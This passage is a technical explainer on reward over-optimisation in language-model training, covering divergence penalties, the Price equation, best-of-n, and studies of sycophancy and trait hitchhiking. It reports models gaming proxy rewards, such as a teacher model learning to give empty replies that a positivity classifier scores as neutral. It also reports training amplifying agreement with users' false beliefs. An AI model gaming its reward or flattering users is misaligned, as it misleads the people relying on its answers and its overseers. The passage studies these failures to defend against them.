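If the proxy overrates each flawed answer by a million points, the average proxy reward still rises by 1,000.

J has the opposite problem, because it can be very large for a small, beneficial change. Suppose the base model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, and training removes that answer without changing the relative probabilities of the others. The KL divergence is −log 0.99 = 0.010 nats, or 0.0145 bits, but J is infinite. If training instead reduces the harmful answer's probability to one in a million, J is finite but almost the same as for the dangerous change.

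| Change | KL (nats) | J (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers rise from e^(−100) to 0.1% | 0.092 | 0.093 | 2.7 × 10³⁷ |
| Harmful answer falls from 1% to 0.0001% | 0.010 | 0.092 | 0.010 |
| Harmful answer falls from 1% to zero | 0.010 | infinite | 0.010 |

The chi-squared divergence separates these cases because it uses w rather than log w. The flawed answers contribute their new probability multiplied by w, which is 0.001 × 2.7 × 10⁴⁰. Like KL and J, it doesn't measure whether a change is good. A policy that learned to give a brilliant but formerly very rare answer would also have an enormous chi-squared divergence.

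### How chi-squared limits the change in true reward

By the Price equation, selection changes the average true reward by the covariance of true reward with w under the base model. A covariance can't be larger than the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of w is the square root of its variance, which is the chi-squared divergence χ². Therefore

|change in true reward| ≤ σ · √χ²,

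where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward under the base model. In the two-answer example, where w is 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, χ² is 0.25. If A has a true reward of 1 and B of 0, σ is 0.5, and the limit of 0.25 equals the actual change. Equality holds whenever the true reward is a linear function of w.

The same argument applies to the proxy's error. The proxy gain minus the true gain is the covariance of the error with w, so it can't exceed √χ² times the standard deviation of the error on the base model's answers. This bound holds even if the error has heavy tails, as long as its variance is finite. Down the table in the 1/t³ example above, χ² rises from about 10,000 to 100 million, while KL falls from 1.06 to 0.00029.

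For best-of-n, w = n · u^(n−1), where u is an answer's quantile. The average of w² is n²/(2n − 1), and subtracting 1 gives

χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1),

or about n/2 when n is large. Mroueh lists this as an upper bound that also covers ties. The next table gives the resulting limit on the change in any reward with a finite variance. For comparison, it includes the KL ceiling, which requires sub-Gaussian rewards, and the actual proxy gain when the proxy is normally distributed. The last three columns are in standard deviations.

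| n | χ² | Limit from χ² | Ceiling from KL | Gain, normal proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 499 | 22 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| 60,000 | 29,999 | 173 | 4.5 | 4.3 |

At the same proxy gain, the exponential tilt has a smaller J than best-of-n but a much larger χ², about 36,000 against 499 for best-of-1,000. Its χ² is larger because the tilt puts no fixed limit on w, whereas best-of-n never multiplies a probability by more than n.

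The limit is too weak to be useful for most heavily trained models. χ² is always at least e^KL − 1, with KL in nats, so a policy at 10 nats has a χ² of at least 22,000, which allows the true reward to change by 148 standard deviations. At 50 nats, the limit allows a change of 70 billion standard deviations. Much of that divergence may come from harmless changes in wording, which loosen the bound just as exploitation of the proxy does.

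χ² is also hard to estimate. In the example with flawed answers, nearly all of χ² comes from 0.1% of the new policy's answers, so a sample of a few hundred will usually contain none of those answers.

### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn a bound of this kind into a training objective. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation ρ on the base policy's behaviour. With both gains in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

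true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]/ρ.

This follows from the covariance argument. In standard units, the proxy equals ρ times the true reward plus a remainder with standard deviation √(1 − ρ²). Selection can change the average of the remainder by at most that standard deviation times √χ².

The guarantee can help a developer decide when to stop optimising. For best-of-n with a normally distributed proxy that has a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward, the guaranteed true gain peaks at 0.45 standard deviations at n = 5 and falls to zero at n = 22. The guarantee is very cautious, since if the proxy and the true reward were jointly normal, the true gain at n = 22 would be 1.5 standard deviations and still rising. To estimate the correlation, the developer needs enough true-reward measurements on the base policy's outputs.

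Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward during training. They compare occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, this is the same as comparing answer distributions. In longer tasks, a slight change in each action can lead the policy into situations the base policy rarely reaches. One of their environments simulates insulin treatment, with a proxy that overweights the cost of insulin. A policy can give slightly less insulin each time and let glucose drift far outside the healthy range.

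The experiments covered five environments, with five training runs per setting. The table gives the median true reward in two of these environments, with the best penalty strength for each method.

| Method | Chatbot training | Glucose control (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 16.37 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL between actions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared between actions | 16.94 | −74.8 |
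| KL between occupancy measures | – | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared between occupancy measures | – | −47.6 |

The evidence is strong for having some penalty but weaker for choosing chi-squared over KL, since the chatbot results differ by 0.13 and the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27. In glucose control, comparing occupancy measures instead of single actions mattered much more than the choice of divergence. Choosing the best penalty strength also required the true reward, which a developer would not normally have in full.

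The occupancy version requires extra computation. Developers have to train a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, alternating between training it and training the policy.

### Coverage

Theorists of reinforcement learning use a closely related quantity, called coverage, to measure how well the base model's answers represent those of a better policy p. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the average of p/p₀ over answers drawn from p, which equals 1 + χ². A large value means that the base model covers p poorly, because p gives answers that the base model rarely writes. A reward model that is accurate on the base model's answers may be wrong about these rare ones.

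Let C be this value for the policy that an algorithm tries to match, and ε the proxy's root-mean-square error on the base model's answers. The paper proves that, in the worst case, every algorithm falls short of that policy by at least ε√C/4 in true reward, however much computation it uses. Best-of-n can do worse. The bound on its shortfall is the sum of two terms. The first falls roughly as C/n and reflects the risk that none of the n draws is good. The second grows as ε√n and reflects the risk of picking a flawed answer. This second term matches the covariance bound, since χ² for best-of-n is about n/2.

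Huang, Block and colleagues therefore propose inference-time pessimism, which replaces the KL penalty by one on β · χ²/2. The optimal density ratio is then

w = max(0, r − λ)/β,

where the constant λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The ratio grows linearly with the reward, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.02, no answer can become more than 51 times as probable. A KL penalty with the same β could multiply the probability of a rare, high-scoring answer by almost e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹.

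The method needs no training. It draws n answers from the base model to estimate λ, then accepts or rejects answers one at a time, with an acceptance probability proportional to w. More draws bring the result closer to the intended policy but do not increase the optimisation, which depends only on β, whereas n in best-of-n sets both the amount of computation and the strength of selection.

Both methods could draw up to 8,192 answers per question from the small model Phi-3-Mini. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 5.6%, while inference-time pessimism raised it by 0.9%, a gain about as large as its margin of error. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimism by 12.4%. Many of the differences are not statistically significant. The paper suggests that best-of-n was already close to optimal because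 the tasks had only right and wrong answers, which means the ideal policy multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same factor.

The main benefit therefore seems to be protection against a poor reward model. But developers have to choose β, and the best value depends on C and ε, which are unknown. The number of draws needed for the guarantee also grows as 1/ε, compared with ε^(−2/3) for the weaker guarantee of best-of-n. Ignoring constants, the stronger guarantee needs ten times as many draws at ε = 0.001.

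Related work applies the idea at other stages. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) changes one line of the DPO objective so that the implied reward depends on w + log w instead of log w alone. The added term penalises very large density ratios much more heavily. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) studies the model before any optimisation. It argues that the probability a pre-trained model gives to good answers determines whether best-of-n and further training can succeed, and that the usual training loss can be a poor predictor of their success. Like the KL divergence, that loss is an average of logarithms, so it can be small even when the ratios on a few answers are large.

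### Tail-aware bounds

KL and chi-squared belong to one family, the Rényi divergences. For an order α above 1,

D_α(p₁‖p₀) = log E₀[w^α]/(α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2. Higher orders give more weight to large density ratios. When the probability of the flawed answers rises from e^(−100) to 0.1%, the KL divergence is 0.092 nats, but the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 86 nats.

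Zhang and colleagues use the Rényi divergences D_α to bound the average reward when tails are heavier than exponential. They assume that the probability of a reward more than t from the average falls at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ), up to a constant factor, where K sets the scale and θ the heaviness of the tail. Rewards are sub-Gaussian when θ = 2, have exponential tails when θ = 1 and have heavy tails when θ is below 1. Under this assumption, the reward gain grows at most like D_α^(1/θ), so a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence also bounds the proxy reward. For best-of-n, the bound grows like (log n)^(1/θ), which is (log n)^2 when θ = 0.5.

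These limits contain constants that remain even when the divergence is zero, so they are of little use when the change is small. They also don't apply to tails that fall only as a power of t, such as the 1/t³ example, although the chi-squared bound covers that example.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by giving a reward model artificially heavy tails. They raised the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign, which leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the modified scores and judged it with a stronger "gold" reward model. The gold reward rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

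A second experiment used a less artificial source of extreme scores. It fed the policy's token IDs directly into a reward model with a different vocabulary, so training could find meaningless sequences that scored highly. The gold reward again eventually fell with the KL penalty but levelled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4.

The comparison favours the Rényi penalties somewhat, because all runs used the same coefficient and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL. Some of the improvement may come from a stricter penalty. Runs with a range of KL coefficients would show how much of the improvement is due to the choice of divergence.

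### Limits relative to a model that imitates people

A KL penalty can also fail because the base model is a poor standard of acceptable behaviour. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers trust the people whose text a base model imitates, but the model only approximates those people. KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so a policy can have a small divergence from the base model and an infinite divergence from the people. For example, if people never take some action but the base model gives it a probability of 0.1%, a policy identical to the base model has zero KL divergence from the model and infinite KL divergence from the people.

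The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program as an explanation of human behaviour and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. For every program that imitates people, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some unprecedented event, then maximises the proxy reward. Both programs fit the data equally well, because the event has not yet occurred. If the extra instructions take 400 bits, the imitator must give the longer program at least 2^(−400) of the shorter one's weight. A policy can therefore get near-optimal proxy reward after the event with a KL divergence from the imitator of about 400 bits, or 277 nats.

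The switch adds the same KL divergence however long the policy continues afterwards. More training data hardly raises this amount, because simple new events keep occurring. Since the policy incurs this divergence only once, a KL limit on each answer gives little protection over many answers. The theorem doesn't establish how many bits the switch would take for a real language model, which is not an ideal imitator.

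Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student, and a trained copy played the teacher. The teacher's reward was an automatic classifier's score for how positive the student's replies sounded. The network's design limited the total KL divergence to 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

The trained teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more empty replies. It used most of the budget in the first few turns. After that, empty replies added little KL divergence, because the base model assigns high probability to continuing an established pattern. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were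 at least as frequent, even though the KL per token was lower.

GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat teacher's in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat teacher's in 85%. The experiment had only three runs at each budget, and the researchers had discarded a fourth 10-nat run because it learned too little. The result is still a clear example of a policy exploiting a proxy within a budget many developers would consider small.

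Replacing KL with another divergence from the same base model would not fix the underlying problem. Cohen and colleagues show that total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved, would be worse. With a total variation budget of 0.1%, a policy could assign 0.1% probability to an action that a perfect imitator would never take, whereas any finite KL budget would rule that action out.

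Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base model with a "pessimistic" imitator, which considers all sufficiently plausible explanations of human behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Where the explanations disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. If the correct explanation is among those considered, a system's KL divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the people themselves, so limiting the first also limits the second. The exact method is impossible to compute, and nobody has built a language model that approximates it well. The requests for help would also interrupt the system's work, and Cohen and colleagues accept that the method could limit how far a system surpasses human performance.

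## Whether selection favours the true reward

All the divergences so far depend only on p₀ and p₁, so none of them can distinguish a helpful change from a harmful one. The Price equation can, because it includes the trait of interest. Let r be an answer's proxy reward and v its true reward. Training changes how often a model gives an answer but not how good that answer is, so only the selection term remains:

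change in true reward = Cov(w, v),

with the covariance running over the base model's answers. The proxy rises by Cov(w, r) for the same reason, and subtracting one from the other gives

growth of the gap between proxy and true reward = Cov(w, r − v).

In the two-answer example, w is 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B. The true reward rises if people give A one point and B none, because Cov(w, v) is then 0.25, but it falls if they give B the point instead, because the covariance is then −0.25. The KL divergence is 0.19 bits and J is 0.40 bits in both cases.

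### Over-optimisation as a covariance

Writers disagree about whether over-optimisation begins when the proxy rises faster than the true reward or when the true reward falls. The proxy has gained more than the true reward if Cov(w, r − v) is positive, and the true reward is below its starting value if Cov(w, v) is negative. To find the true reward's peak, a developer has to apply the equation to one update at a time, using the policy just before the update as p₀. The peak comes when Cov(w, v) for the next update reaches zero. At that point, Cov(w, v) for the whole run is usually still positive.

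A covariance is the product of a correlation and two standard deviations, so

Cov(w, v) = correlation of w and v × σ × √χ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward. The chi-squared limit in the previous section is the special case in which the correlation is 1 or −1. A divergence can therefore limit the size of the change, but the correlation determines its direction and how much of the limit it uses.

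Whether selecting for a proxy raises the true reward depends only on how the two correlate within each prompt. The density ratio w averages one on every prompt, so training cannot shift probability from hard questions to easy ones. Suppose a proxy gives higher scores to answers to easy questions, which are usually better than answers to hard ones, but cannot rank two answers to the same question. It would correlate well with the true reward on a mixed dataset, but selecting for it would leave the true reward unchanged.

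### Equal bits, unequal gains

Suppose the proxy reward r and the true reward are jointly normal on the base model's answers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with correlation ρ. The true reward then equals ρr plus a remainder that is independent of r. An exponential tilt that raises the average proxy reward by k doesn't change the remainder's distribution, so it raises the average true reward by ρk.

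The table uses a proxy gain of 3.24 standard deviations, the same as for best-of-1,000.

| ρ | Change in true reward | Growth of the gap | KL (nats) | J (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.92 | 0.32 | 5.3 | 10.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 2.27 | 5.3 | 10.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 3.24 | 5.3 | 10.5 |
| −0.3 | −0.97 | 4.21 | 5.3 | 10.5 |

Best-of-1,000 changes the true reward by the same amounts as the tilt, although its J is 95 times as large. True gains can also differ threefold when J is equal. In this model, any method that selects purely on the proxy score raises the true reward by ρ times the proxy gain. A trained model need not follow this rule, because training can also favour some answers over others with the same proxy score.

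### What makes the true reward fall

If ρ is positive, the true reward in this model keeps rising with further optimisation. Among answers with proxy score r, the average true reward is ρr, so answers with higher scores are better on average. Each extra nat of optimisation raises the true reward less than the one before.

Gao and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent normal noise. In raw units, the true reward then rises by a fixed share of the proxy gain, equal to the variance of the true reward divided by the variance of the proxy. This share is ρ², which is 81% for ρ = 0.9 and 9% for ρ = 0.3. They call the loss "regressional" Goodhart, a term from a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant. But their gold reward fell, so noise of this kind can't be the whole explanation.

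To get a peak followed by a fall, the line relating true reward to proxy score has to bend downwards at high scores. For example, let

v = 0.9r − 0.15(r² − 1) + remainder,

with just enough independent variation in the remainder to keep the standard deviation of v at 1. The correlation between proxy and true reward on the base model's answers is still exactly 0.9. After a tilt that raises the proxy by k, the average true reward is 0.9k − 0.15k².

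| Proxy gain k | KL (nats) | J (nats) | True gain, straight line | True gain, bent line | Cov(r, v) after the tilt, bent line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 9 | 2.7 | 1.35 | 0 |
| 6 | 18 | 36 | 5.4 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 8 | 32 | 64 | 7.2 | −2.4 | −1.5 |

The last column is the rate at which a slightly stronger tilt would raise the true reward. It starts at 0.9, reaches zero at the peak and then turns negative. With the straight line, it stays at 0.9.

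Since the KL divergence is k²/2, the true gain with the bent line is 1.27√KL − 0.3 KL. Gao and colleagues fitted a law of the same form to best-of-n, although here it describes a tilt. The match shows one way such a law could arise, but it doesn't show that real rewards follow a parabola.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the proxy's errors on answers unlike its training data, which they call "extremal" Goodhart. If the proxy kept rewarding length after extra length stopped helping, the true reward would level off. It would fall only if the extra length made answers worse, and Gao and colleagues report that optimised policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. The heavy-tailed independent errors described in the previous section can bring the true reward back to its starting value but not below it. It drops below that value only if the answers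 that selection favours are worse than the base model's average answer.

If outdated training data cause the bend, collecting fresh comparisons of the current policy's answers should help. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their reinforcement-learning law, in which d is √KL. If developers split a run into m equal stages and retrain the proxy before each, the final gold reward becomes

R = d(α − β log d + β log m).

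According to this formula, two stages double the highest attainable gold reward and place the peak at four times the KL divergence. This assumes that α and β are the same at every stage and that the distances d add across stages. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula, and they note that it must fail with too many stages. Retraining also leaves α unchanged, so it does not reduce the losses from ordinary noise.

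### When selection favours agreement

Shapira and colleagues apply the covariance to sycophancy. Let g be 1 for an answer that endorses the user's false belief and 0 otherwise. Their theorems give the change in the rate of sycophancy as

exponential tilt: Cov(g, exp(r/β))/Z,

best-of-n: n · Cov(g, u^(n−1)),

where u is the answer's proxy-reward quantile. Both are Cov(w, g) with the density ratio written out. If a share s of the base model's answers is sycophantic, the change is also

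s(1 − s)(w₁ − w₀),

where w₁ is the average density ratio of the sycophantic answers and w₀ that of the others.

Shapira and colleagues infer that a base model confident in its own knowledge is safe, because s(1 − s) is then close to zero, which "effectively eliminates the amplification effect". This holds only for mild optimisation. If sycophantic answers receive one more point of reward than the others, a tilt with β = 0.1 raises their share from 0.1% to 96%.

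A weak tilt increases the share of whichever group of answers has the higher average reward. Under a strong tilt, the highest scores in each group matter more and can reverse the direction of change. Suppose 10% of answers are sycophantic, with normally distributed rewards that have an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The other answers' rewards are also normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At β = 2, the tilt lowers the rate of sycophancy to 9.2%. At β = 0.5, it raises the rate to 33%, because the wider distribution contains more of the very highest scores. Anyone who tested only the weak tilt would conclude that the reward model discourages sycophancy.

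The paper traces the difference in average reward to the annotators' choices. If these fit the Bradley-Terry model, the difference equals the average log odds that annotators prefer an agreeing answer to a corrective one. This can be negative even when annotators prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose they prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs, but only 1% of the time in the remaining tenth. They then prefer agreement in 54% of all comparisons, but the average log odds are −0.09, so the learned reward is slightly higher on average for corrective answers.

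Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions from an existing sycophancy benchmark and added a user's mistaken belief to each. In one version, the user suggested a wrong answer. In another, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public reward models scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged the model.

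These answers came from explicit instructions to agree or to correct, so they may differ from what a model would write unprompted. To address this weakness, Shapira and colleagues ran a second experiment with answers from an ordinary instruction-tuned model. They divided the prompts by whether agreement or correction had scored higher, then ran best-of-n. As n grew, sycophancy became more common on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less common on the others. KL grows with n in the same way for both groups, so it could not have predicted the difference.

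A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the original over the full set of prompts. The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, so counting prompts would not have predicted this increase. The overall change is the average of the covariances across prompts, so a minority of prompts with large covariances can outweigh the rest.

### Traits that spread with a correct reward

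An undesirable trait can spread even if the reward contains no errors. In 1959, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes selected only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had spotted coats and floppy ears. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses "hitchhiking" for the same effect in language models, when training amplifies or suppresses a trait that the reward does not explicitly target.

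Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on arithmetic questions with four options, rewarding the model only for choosing the correct one. Except in a control condition, each prompt included a user's guess, which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. The researchers ran each condition three times, with 100 updates per run.

The sycophancy test used 512 separate questions, each in two versions with different wrong guesses from the user. The score is how often the model chose a particular wrong option when the user suggested it, minus how often it chose that option when the user suggested another. A model that always copies the user scores 1, and a model that ignores the guess scores 0.

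Models trained with guesses that were right at least half the time learned to follow almost every wrong guess in the test. In the 10%, 25% and control conditions, the guess had almost no effect by the end of training. Random choice among four options is right 25% of the time, so copying a guess that is right half the time probably earned more reward than the small model's own arithmetic. The covariance between copying and w was positive because copying often led to the right answer. Copying was harmful only on questions where the user was wrong.

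Soubki and colleagues estimated the covariance at every update by sampling answers from the current model and computing the probability the next checkpoint gave to those answers. In every condition, the sum of these estimates was within 0.033 of the directly measured change in sycophancy, averaged over the three runs.

In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base, a 2-billion-parameter model, on school mathematics problems for 20 updates. The traits they tracked were 15 features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate components, few of which are active at any moment. Initially, five features correlated positively with correct answers, five negatively and five hardly at all.

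For internal features, the second term of the Price equation can be nonzero, because training can change the activity that a given text produces. The experiment removed this term by training only the layers after the one that contained the features. The covariance estimates then correlated at 0.98 with the measured changes from one update to the next, with a slope of 1.02. A perfect match would give 1 for both. Since the equation is an identity, these figures mainly show that the samples were large enough.

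The initial correlations were more useful for prediction, though they indicated only the direction of change and not how long it would last. Features that began with a positive correlation generally became more active and those with a negative one less active, but all of them levelled off after three to five updates, while accuracy kept improving.

A trait's covariance with w also doesn't show that the trait caused the reward. Soubki and colleagues show this in a simulation with 8,192 possible answers, where the reward depends only on a hidden quality that correlates with the trait. Training made the trait more common, even though removing it from an answer would not have changed that answer's reward. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) describes the Price equation as a product rule for finite changes, and argues that a related partition by R. A. Fisher can attribute change to causes,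 in the sense of what would have happened otherwise. For a language model, the corresponding test would be to change the reward for the trait and repeat the training.

The covariance also includes the effects of chance. Soubki and colleagues count a trait as a hitchhiker whenever its average covariance over a run is not zero, so a style that spread through random drift would qualify. A baseline run with shuffled rewards could help separate drift from selection.

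Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to identify the causes. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines and models.

### Accounting is not forecasting

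For an exact tilt or best-of-n, w is known in advance for every answer from the base model, so a developer who has true-reward scores for enough of those answers can predict what the optimisation will do. For a trained model, w is unknown until after the update, so Soubki and colleagues describe the Price equation as a way to account for changes rather than to forecast them. Forecasting would require an extra assumption, which physicists call a closure, to link the covariances at one step to those at the next.

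The bent line shows how a forecast can go wrong without a sound assumption. The correlation of 0.9 on the base model's answers does not reveal the peak. The covariance between r² and v, which is −0.3, does reflect the bend, so a developer could estimate the bend from base-model samples and extrapolate. But only one base-model answer in 740 scores higher than a typical answer at the peak. The forecast would be right only if the parabola continued into a range where the developer had hardly any data.

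The covariance also requires true-reward scores from people, a gold model or a checker. Systematic errors in these scores carry over into the result. If annotators favour flattering answers, selection for flattery will look like an improvement in true reward.

Sampling noise is also a problem when w varies widely, because a few answers with very large ratios dominate the estimate. By a common rule of thumb, N weighted samples carry as much information as N/(1 + χ²) unweighted ones. For a tilt with normal rewards, 1 + χ² is exp(k²). With k = 1, 10,000 base-model answers are equivalent to about 3,700 unweighted samples. With k = 2 they are equivalent to 183, and with k = 3.24 to less than one.

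Soubki and colleagues avoid this problem by summing the covariances of many small updates, drawing fresh samples for each. In their simulation, 64 or more samples per update kept the final error below about 0.005, whereas fewer samples gave errors of up to 0.024.

Estimating the total change over a run, however, takes fewer scores if answers from only the first and last policies are scored and their averages subtracted. In the jointly normal model with ρ = 0.9 and 100 updates that each raise the proxy by 0.1 standard deviations, scoring 1,000 answers per update gives the summed covariances a standard error of 0.043 standard deviations of true reward. That takes 100,000 scores, while the direct comparison has a standard error of 0.045 with 2,000 scores.

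For a single update, the covariance is much more precise than a comparison of averages. In the same example, one update raises the true reward by 0.09. Comparing 1,000 answers from before the update with 1,000 from after would give a standard error of 0.045, so the improvement would be hard to distinguish from chance. The covariance from 1,000 answers has a standard error of 0.0043, because it uses the same answers for both policies and most of the noise cancels. A developer could therefore use it to detect that updates had begun to lower the true reward well before the decline was clear from the averages.

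### What a divergence adds

The divergence between neighbouring checkpoints helps show whether a covariance estimate is reliable. Suppose the same update also changes the wording of answers in ways unrelated to either reward, adding 0.5 nats of KL divergence. The true reward still rises by 0.09, but w varies more, which increases the standard error from 0.0043 to 0.043, about the same as for the direct comparison. The chi-squared divergence is a more relevant diagnostic because it is the variance of w, but KL is easier to estimate and would usually reveal the problem.

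Each covariance concerns one trait, whereas the KL ceiling applies to all traits at once, including those nobody has thought to measure. If an update has a KL divergence of 0.005 nats, the share of answers with any given property, such as sycophancy or rudeness, can't change by more than five percentage points on the prompts in question. The guarantee weakens with heavier optimisation and disappears above 2 nats.

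KL can also help in choosing among policies that treat a measured trait equally well. Shapira and colleagues look for a policy that is no more sycophantic than the base model, and many policies meet that condition, including the base model itself. They choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary exponential tilt, in order to keep as much as possible of what training was meant to achieve. The solution is another tilt, with a fixed penalty on sycophantic answers of

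β · log(w₁/w₀)

whenever w₁ exceeds w₀. In the example where sycophancy rose from 10% to 33%, subtracting 0.75 points from every sycophantic answer brings the rate back to 10%. The relative probabilities within each group of answers stay as the original tilt left them.

The penalty depends on a detector that can recognise agreement with a false belief, and optimisation may exploit the detector's errors as it exploits the proxy's. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. They have not tested whether their smaller correction preserves more of the other benefits of training than a cruder penalty.
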